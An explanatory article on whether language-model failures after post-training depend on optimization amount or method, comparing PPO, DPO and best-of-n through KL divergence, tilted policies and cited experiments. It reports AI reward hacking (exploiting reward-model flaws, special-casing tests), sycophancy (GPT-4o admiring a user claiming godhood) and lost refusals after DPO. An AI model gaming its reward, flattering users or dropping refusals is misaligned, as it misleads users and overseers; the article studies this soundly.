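# Do language model failures depend on how hard a model is optimized or on the training method?

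## The question, the training methods and the distance measure

Developers first train a language model on a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then use post-training to steer it towards answers that people prefer. In much of post-training, a procedure scores the model's answers, and the developer optimizes the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked. With strong enough optimization, the score can rise without that quality improving. The model may then flatter its users, exploit mistakes in the scoring, or stop refusing requests that it used to refuse.

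Developers can optimize a model in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers from the model, scores them and adjusts the weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. If a developer replaces PPO with DPO or best-of-n and moves the model's outputs equally far from where they began, should the developer expect the same failures?

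Language model failures could depend on the amount of optimization, in which case models equally far from the starting model would fail to the same degree. They could instead depend on the training method, with each method causing its own kind of failure even at the same distance. Or they could depend on the direction of optimization, meaning that what the score selects for matters more than distance or method.

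If failures depend on the amount of optimization, a developer who has found how far PPO can safely go can apply the same limit to DPO. If they depend on the method, the developer has to find a new limit for each method. If they depend on the direction of optimization, limiting the distance gives little protection, because a short move towards a bad target can do more harm than a long move towards a good one. Failures could also depend on a combination of these, with direction determining which failure appears, for example, and amount determining how bad it gets.

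### What counts as a failure

The clearest safety failure is a loss of refusal, where a model that used to decline harmful requests starts to help with them. Honesty is harder to assess. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, but its researchers had trouble measuring the last two. They couldn't directly observe what a model believes, so they measured truthfulness instead, by how often a model made things up and by its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of test questions. For harm, they first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped that question because it took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They then asked about narrower matters, such as violent content or the denigration of a protected class.

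When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the InstructGPT labelers also prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The researchers therefore trained the models toward a different standard from the one they used to evaluate them, regardless of how hard they optimized.

Sycophancy, or flattery, is closely related to honesty. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes how GPT-4o, after an April 2025 update, responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

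Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task as intended. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to the gap between an imperfect reward model and what people want, which an algorithm optimizing for high reward will exploit. A typical example is a coding model that writes special cases for the expected tests.

Researchers also test stated dispositions, meaning what a model writes when asked about its own preferences, such as whether it would want to avoid being shut down. These answers are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of what the model would do with real tools, and a change in them may only be a change in how the model talks.

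### The reference model and the reward model

All the methods start from a reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before the optimization under study. We write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 training prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors helped produce the data.

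Good demonstrations are expensive, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, point out. So the next step collects comparisons. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and mark one as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$. The developer then takes a language model, swaps its final layer for one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, and fits that number to the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model:

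$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward difference of 0 predicts an even split between annotators, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Adding a constant to every reward leaves these predictions unchanged, so a reward has meaning only relative to a baseline.

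This reward model is only a rough measure of human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the gold reward is the better standard it approximates. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

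### Four ways to push

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method. The system draws $n$ answers from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. No weights change, but the system has to generate all $n$ answers for every query. The only setting is $n$. At $n=1$ the output is the reference model's own, and larger values optimize harder for reward. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

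Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples and scores answers as best-of-N sampling does, then trains the model only on the highest-scoring answers, using the ordinary supervised loss. In the RAFT procedure of Dong and colleagues, the model answers each prompt in a batch $K$ times, a reward model picks the best answer, and the model fine-tuned on those best answers samples the next batch. This loop, also called expert iteration, repeats until the reward stops rising. Optimization pressure depends on $K$ and the number of rounds, and the two compound. If fine-tuning copied the distribution of best answers perfectly, five rounds at $K=4$ would equal best-of-1,024 sampling. In practice, fine-tuning copies it imperfectly and also changes answers to prompts outside the batch.

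Developers can also choose whether to select the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. In one of Lambert's examples, with five prompts and four answers each, selecting the top five overall takes two answers from one prompt and none from another. The choice therefore affects which prompts the model trains on as well as how well it performs.

DPO involves no sampling from the model under training and no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that reinforcement learning on preferences commonly uses, the expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference model:

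$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference of two rewards, which leaves a loss in the model's own probabilities:

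$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs the model still orders wrongly. Training is offline, meaning the data stay fixed while the model changes.

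In the objective, $\beta$ sets the penalty on distance, so a larger value keeps the model closer to its reference. Lambert describes $\beta$ as setting the KL divergence explicitly, which is true of the exact solution. But a real run may not reach that solution, and $\beta$ also multiplies the preference signal inside the loss. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which sweeps $\beta$ to study DPO, accordingly treats a larger value as more pressure. In *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), which adds clipping and a KL penalty to an offline preference loss, KL divergence rose from 0.8 to 1.2 as $\beta$ went from 0.05 to 0.5. The paper attributes this to the signal growing in proportion to $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ is therefore not enough to determine how far a model moved, and the distance has to be measured.

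PPO is an on-policy policy-gradient method for reinforcement learning, so at each step the model as updated so far answers a fresh batch of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from each score as the distance penalty. The update then makes answers that score higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO estimates the expected score with a second learned network. GRPO, a close relative, instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) presents the GRPO objective alongside PPO's.

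In PPO, the penalty $\beta$ and the number of training steps control how hard the model is optimized. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this limit is measured from a recent version of the model, not the original. Many small updates can therefore move the model far from the original. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues set the explicit penalty to zero and relied on the number of steps to control optimization.

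### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outcomes, refusal or compliance. The reference model refuses 90% of the time and complies 10%. After optimization, the model does each 50% of the time. The divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats.

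Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result to about 0.37 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, although people in the field call it one. The version above, which averages over the optimized model's answers, is the reverse KL. The swapped version, which averages over the reference model's answers, is the forward KL. If the optimized model in the example always refuses, the reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, but the forward KL is infinite, because the reference model sometimes gives an answer that the optimized model never gives.

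Post-training penalties normally use reverse KL. Algorithms can estimate it by sampling from the model under training and averaging the difference in log-probability between that model and the initial one. Dong and colleagues chose it because it discourages answers that the initial model would hardly ever give. It penalizes a model only lightly for no longer giving some of the initial model's answers, so the model can lose much of its variety with only a small increase in KL.

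The same two forms of KL also measure the gap between the model under training and the ideal policy. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) argues that DPO minimizes the forward KL to that policy, whereas the original objective minimizes the reverse KL. Minimizing forward KL requires the model to cover every kind of answer the ideal policy favours, while minimizing reverse KL lets it settle on the main one. A model with unlimited capacity would reach the ideal policy either way, but real models fall short of it and may do so differently depending on which KL they minimize.

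If no two sampled answers tie in reward, the distance for best-of-n is $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 0.64 nats at $n=4$, 6 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n=60{,}000$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) stresses that this value is the same for every prompt. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses a two-outcome model to show that the error from ties can grow without bound. The error also grows this way in the refusal example. If the reward favours compliance, best-of-4 raises compliance from 10% to 34%, and the true distance is 0.22 nats instead of 0.64. However large $n$ gets, the true distance never passes $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The formula is probably fine for long free-form answers, where ties are rare, but it overstates the distance for short answers or pass-or-fail rewards.

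Studies then average the divergence over prompts, which can hide large changes on a few of them. Suppose 1% of the prompts are harmful requests, and training takes the model from refusing 99% of them to refusing 1%, with no change anywhere else. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats on those prompts but 0.045 nats on average. According to its formula, best-of-n spreads its KL evenly over prompts, whereas a trained model can concentrate its KL on a few. Two methods with the same average may therefore have changed the model's behavior on very different prompts.

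Papers also report the divergence in different units. Rafailov and colleagues sum it over all the tokens of an answer. *Proximal Preference Optimization* reports the mean per token, which is 1.125 for DPO and 2.764 for KTO, a related method that learns from answers individually labeled good or bad. A mean of 0.1 nats per token over a 200-token answer equals a sum of 20 nats.

A matched-KL comparison compares methods at the same KL divergence from the same reference model. Rafailov and colleagues ran an early one on a toy task, writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained 22 models, with target KLs from 3 to 12 for PPO and $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and measured reward and KL on test prompts every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL, even against a version of PPO with access to the true reward. This result is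 evidence about efficiency, but the task could not reveal safety failures.

### Other measures of pressure

Two alternatives to KL divergence for measuring how hard a model has been optimized are the proxy reward gained and the number of training steps. Steps are the easiest to count but the worst for comparing methods, because best-of-n has no training steps and the size of a step depends on the learning rate. Proxy reward is what the optimizer maximizes, but comparing methods by it requires a common reward model, and DPO doesn't train one.

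Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with $\log n$ in best-of-n and roughly with the square of the step count in PPO without a penalty. PPO also needed far more KL for the same amount of optimization. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms, because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a tiny, targeted change can alter its behaviour while barely increasing KL. When they compared the two methods by proxy reward instead, the methods looked more alike.

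Reward and KL can also move separately within a single method. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes three GRPO variants from a project to reduce sycophancy. In the naive variant, reward rose early, then collapsed as KL rose and the answers shrank to almost nothing. A minimum answer length stabilized the second variant. The final variant had the strongest reward growth, and its KL stayed close to zero throughout.

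## The case for amount: several methods share one optimal policy

PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling are very different procedures, but PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy, and best-of-n comes close to it. This is the main theoretical reason to expect failures to depend on the amount of optimization. If every method reached that policy for the same reward, two optimized models could differ only in how far they had moved from the starting model.

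### The exact solution

For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, makes it one:

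$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so the maximum is at $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues derive this tilted policy in the same way.

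The tilted policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ leaves the reference model almost unchanged, while a $\beta$ near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answer. As $\beta$ falls, the tilted policies form a single curve that starts at the reference model, and KL rises steadily along it. For a fixed reward, each KL budget therefore matches one policy on the curve. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that no other policy within that budget has as high an expected reward.

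The last equation also shows that a policy falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. If two methods come close to the maximum, their policies must therefore both be close to $\pi^*$. Yang and colleagues prove a version for fixed budgets. If a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$.

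This limits how differently the two policies can behave. By Pinsker's inequality, if two policies are $k$ nats apart, the probability of any event under one is within $\sqrt{k/2}$ of its probability under the other. At 0.02 nats, for example, their refusal rates on a prompt can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This argument applies regardless of the method used to train either model.

### How DPO reaches the same policy

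Taking the logarithm of the tilted policy and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy it produces:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z\big]$$

The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The method depends on this cancellation, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it in practice. The DPO loss replaces $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, and training adjusts the weights until the predicted preferences fit the annotators' choices. A perfect fit to every comparison determines the ratios between the answers' probabilities, and because the probabilities sum to one, the ratios determine the probabilities themselves. If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward $r$, the result is the tilted policy for $r$. PPO has the same optimum if it uses the same $\beta$ and a reward model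 that has learned $r$ exactly.

DPO therefore still has a reward, which is implicit in the policy. In an early online discussion of DPO, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave said he expected its incentives to be similar to those of RL with a KL penalty, since DPO is derived from that objective. He suspected that reward hacking was still a problem but had become implicit, and he suggested testing this with the approach of Gao and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues also left open how overoptimization would show up in direct preference training, and whether a slight late decline in their dialogue results was a case of it.

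They also relied on the equivalence in their own evaluation. On the dialogue task, they could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat its base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO-level performance, partly because both methods optimize the same reward.

### Best-of-n as a tilt by rank

Best-of-n doesn't solve the objective, but it also reweights the reference model. Let $Q(y)$ be the probability that a fresh reference sample scores no higher than $y$, so that $Q$ is the answer's percentile. For $y$ to win, the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower, which has probability $Q(y)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, so if repeated answers are rare, the best-of-n policy is

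$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = n\,Q(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* places best-of-n, PPO and DPO in one class, where each policy is the reference model multiplied by a function that never decreases as the reward rises. The function is an exponential of the reward for PPO and DPO, and a power of the reward's percentile for best-of-n.

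Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also belongs to this class. Supervised training on best-of-n samples has the best-of-n policy as its optimum, and the paper constructs a loss that has the same optimum using pairs of best and worst samples. Methods that share an optimum can still produce very different policies after the same amount of training. In the paper's experiments, the supervised version improved only marginally on the reference model because it used the data inefficiently.

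The paper also finds the policy with the highest win rate at each KL. The win rate is how often an answer from the optimized model beats one from the reference model. That policy is again a tilt, but it uses the reward's percentile instead of the raw reward. Best-of-n wins $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 66.7% at $n=2$, while the best possible win rate at that KL is about 67.6%. The gap is smaller at larger $n$. So best-of-n is almost optimal for winning comparisons, but it can be further from optimal for average reward, which also depends on the sizes of the reward differences.

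### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n also comes from percentiles. A reference sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, and the best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many papers treated this as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that it is only an upper bound. An answer with probability $p$ takes up a stretch of length $p$ on the percentile scale, say from $a$ to $b$, and best-of-n returns it with probability $b^n - a^n$. The density in the integral rises from $a$ to $b$, but every point in the stretch is the same answer, so the real policy corresponds to a constant density there, equal to the average. Replacing a varying density with its average can't increase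 the KL divergence, so the true value, summed over all answers, is at most the integral.

The error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two reference samples are identical. When the researchers asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at about $n=20$.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The first is a refusal, and the third exploits a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-2 returns the refusal only if both samples are refusals, which has probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. It returns the second answer with probability $0.99^2 - 0.9^2 \approx 0.170$ and the exploit with probability $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.020$. The true KL divergence is 0.037 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

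A tilted policy with $1/\beta$ of about 0.625 also has a KL of 0.037 nats. The table compares the two, and compares best-of-100 with its matching tilt, where $1/\beta$ is about 3.47.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Best-of-2 | Tilt at the same KL | Best-of-100 | Tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 90% | 81.0% | 81.6% | 0.003% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary answer | 1 | 9% | 17.0% | 15.2% | 36.6% | 20.4% |
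| Exploit | 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 63.4% | 73.2% |
| KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

At the lower KL, the two policies have expected rewards of 0.210 and 0.216 and are only 0.0035 nats apart, but the exploit is 1.6 times as common under the tilt. That difference barely changes an average over all answers, though it matters to a developer mainly worried about rare failures.

The policies differ because best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the answers, while the tilt also depends on how large the reward is. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$. If the exploit scored 5 instead of 2, the best-of-2 column would not change, but a tilt with the same KL would produce the exploit 4.4% of the time. A tilt that used percentiles instead of raw rewards would produce it 2.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as best-of-2 does.

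At the higher KL, the gap is much wider for refusals. Best-of-100 refuses about 3 times in 100,000 and the tilt about 6 times in 100, although both are at a KL of 3.14 nats. They are 0.12 nats apart, so by Pinsker's inequality their rates of any one behavior can differ by up to 25 percentage points.

An inaccurate KL value can also distort a comparison between methods. In this example, a researcher who trusted the formula would compare best-of-2 with a tilted policy at 0.193 nats, which produces the exploit 8.0% of the time. That is four times the best-of-2 rate, but most of the gap would come from the wrong KL value rather than the method.

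### When the gap closes

Yang and colleagues prove that the gap between best-of-n and the tilted policy closes as answers get longer, under the simplifying assumptions that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. For answers of $m$ tokens and a budget of $\delta$ nats per token, they set $n = e^{m\delta}$, which keeps best-of-n within the budget. They show that the mix of tokens in the winning sample approaches the mix under the tilted policy, so the two rewards per token become equal. Their earlier result on near-optimal policies then implies that the distributions are close.

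The theorem shows only that the KL between the two policies, divided by the length of the answer, goes to zero. The total KL could still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the length. The required $n$ is also very large. A budget of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens needs $e^{20}$ samples, or about 485 million. The researchers' numerical checks at practical values of $n$ are more encouraging. With randomly generated models and rewards, the two policies stayed within 0.01 nats of each other for every $n$ up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs, and less than 0.5 nats apart when there were fewer than 10.

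*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the theorem from independent tokens, which are a poor model of language, to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local terms. This form suits a penalty on repeated words better than a judgment of whether a whole answer is honest.

They also work out when the two policies coincide exactly for a single-step output. Best-of-n weights an answer by $Q^{n-1}$ and the tilt weights it by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the two match only if $Q$ is an exponential function of the reward, up to some maximum reward. Most answers then score close to the maximum and a few score far below it. A reward distribution with a few outliers at the top has the opposite shape, and reward hacking is most likely among those outliers.

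*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) brings best-of-n closer to the tilted policy by picking one of the $n$ samples at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, instead of always returning the best. The KL gap from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 nats with 14 samples at $\beta = 0.5$, but requires about 55,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Harder optimization (smaller $\beta$) therefore takes more samples to be sure of closely matching the tilted policy. Ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee. In the paper's three-answer example, it fell short of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL until $n$ was about 50.

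Two policies can also differ even when their trade-off curves are similar. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* compares best-of-n with the tilted policies on another three-answer model, with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The curves of win rate against KL nearly coincide, but the policies can be very different. This is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, whose limit of $\epsilon/\beta$ allows a large difference in behavior for a tiny difference in reward when $\beta$ is small.

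### What the equivalence assumes

Several methods end at the same policy only if they optimize the same reward and there is enough preference data to determine that reward. The network also has to be able to represent the tilted policy, training has to reach it, and the reference model has to give every possible answer some probability. Real training doesn't meet most of these conditions.

The same-reward condition probably matters most for safety. PPO and best-of-n can share a reward model, and then they share its errors. DPO fits its own implicit reward. This agrees with the reward model if the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators and both fits are perfect, but *BoNBoN Alignment* points out that it is not obvious when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Reward hacking exploits errors in the reward, and separately fitted rewards can have different errors, so two models could match in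 KL and average quality while exploiting different errors.

Real preference data are also sparse, and annotators often label a pair only once. The DPO loss on such a pair has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as the model makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The data alone therefore do not stop the model at the tilted policy, and DPO has its own failures when the model is not at that optimum.

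The derivation treats the probability of each answer to each prompt as a separate number that training can set freely. A neural network computes all these probabilities with the same weights, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights.

Training rarely reaches the exact optimum. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. The optimum is then to give only the top-scoring answer, so the model they measured at each step was partway through training and not a solution of the penalized objective. Rafailov and colleagues kept the penalty and still got different rewards from PPO and DPO at the same KL, although the two methods have the same objective.

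The last condition holds in theory, because a language model gives almost any string a tiny positive probability. It fails in practice because samples and datasets never contain most of those strings. Suppose a glitch string has reference probability $10^{-12}$ and scores 2.76 points more than every ordinary answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tilted policy outputs it about half the time, at a KL of about 13 nats. Best-of-n needs more than a million samples per query to reach that KL, and it would still return the glitch only about once in a million queries. PPO can only reinforce strings it samples, so it would probably miss the glitch too, and this imperfect optimization would leave the model safer than the theoretical optimum.

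Even if all the conditions held, the developer would have to measure KL accurately. *BoNBoN Alignment* warns that this is hard with limited samples, and that policies at the same KL might behave very differently. In its experiments, response length varied widely without a matching change in the estimated KL.

The equivalence also holds only for a fixed reward. In the tilted policy, $\beta$ sets how far the model moves, but $r$ determines which answers gain probability. A different reward produces a different curve from the same reference model. So a developer who finds 10 nats safe with one reward can't infer from the theory that 10 nats is safe with another.

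## The case for method: how offline preference training fails in its own way

DPO and PPO share an optimal policy only under conditions that real training rarely meets. When training stops short of that optimum, they can produce different models because they learn from different answers and follow different optimization paths.

DPO can raise the probability of answers that nobody compared and lower the probability of answers that annotators preferred. In one experiment, it made a model refuse far fewer harmful requests, even though the labels always ranked refusing above complying.

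### Answers that nobody labeled

The DPO loss depends on the model only through the margin in each pair, which is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. If training cuts the probability of both answers to a tenth, the margin and the loss stay the same. The lost probability moves to other answers, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Annotators compared only A and B, and they preferred A once and B once. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model does too. A model that answers A half the time and B half the time meets that condition, but so does a model that always gives the unrated answer C.

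The argument extends to real datasets. Each possible prompt-answer pair gets its own coordinate, and each comparison becomes a vector with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 everywhere else. The loss depends only on the products of these vectors with the change in log-probability from the reference model. There are far more coordinates than comparisons, so the log-probabilities can change in many directions without affecting the loss. Some of those directions lower the log-probabilities of all the labeled answers to a prompt together, which moves probability to the unlabeled ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues prove that if such a direction exists and every prompt has an unlabeled answer, the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unlabeled answers.

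They then used a toy task to test whether training drifts that way. Each answer was a path through a tree with three choices at every step, and the data contained one comparison between two paths. They trained a small recurrent network on the preferred path, then applied DPO or one of two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin. With all three methods, the network assigned substantial probability to paths outside the pair, while the paths in the pair became less likely.

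Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO can reach from a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. Their counterexample again has three answers. The reference model splits its probability evenly between A and B and never gives C, and the data contain one label, A over B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B has no probability, however A and C share the rest, so a model that answers C 90% of the time and A the other 10% minimizes it. PPO can't produce that model, because the tilted policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor, which leaves C's at zero.

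This proof requires C to have a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never assign. If C had a tiny reference probability, like the glitch string in the earlier example, the 90% policy could be optimal for PPO too, because nothing in the data would stop a reward model from overrating C. PPO would still almost never sample C, whereas a DPO update can raise C's probability even if C is never sampled or scored. The two methods therefore differ more in which policies training finds than in which policies are optimal.

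Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, where the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained for PPO also overrated some uncovered answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from following it, and PPO learned the best policy.

### PPO's version of the problem

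PPO also moves outside its data, but in a different way. The reward model learns from answers that the starting model wrote. As PPO changes the model, its answers become less like those training answers, and the reward model gives some poor ones high scores. The KL penalty is meant to limit this, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues note that it has not been enough on its own to prevent reward hacking.

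However, a developer has a better chance of noticing PPO's failure. PPO scores the model's answers with a reward model during training, so the developer can read the highest-scoring answers and see what is wrong with them. DPO generates no answers during training, and its training statistics are a poor guide to answer quality. Across the DPO models that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had much relation to it.

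### Safety training with mismatched data

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on safety. They started from Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on the general Alpaca instruction set, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset whose answer pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they marked the more helpful answer as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They scored the results using models released with the dataset. In the table, the first three changes to DPO are cumulative, and helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

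| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Same, without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO repeated on the model's own answers, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

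Plain DPO did badly here, but most of the deficit went away without any change to the loss. Supervised training on the dataset's safe answers, which brought the starting model closer to the preference data, added 16 points. Removing pairs with the same safety label added another 24. With fresh answers in each round, DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. Xu and colleagues compared finished models, not models at equal KL, so the table doesn't show whether plain DPO moved the model too far or in a poor direction.

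DPO failed more visibly on programming problems. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems and the PPO model 22.4%. The DPO model solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

Their results also show that PPO's performance depends heavily on how it is set up. On the introductory problems of another coding benchmark, APPS, a basic PPO setup cut the share that the model solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. After they normalized the reward signal, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the trained one, PPO reached 44.4%. The better setup beat the basic one by 26 points and repeated DPO by 10.

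### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also go wrong on the labeled answers. Suppose the winner and the loser each start at 40%, and training lowers the winner to 20% and the loser to 2%. The loss has fallen because the winner is now ten times as likely as the loser, but the winner is half as likely as before, and the total probability of all other answers has risen from 20% to 78%. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

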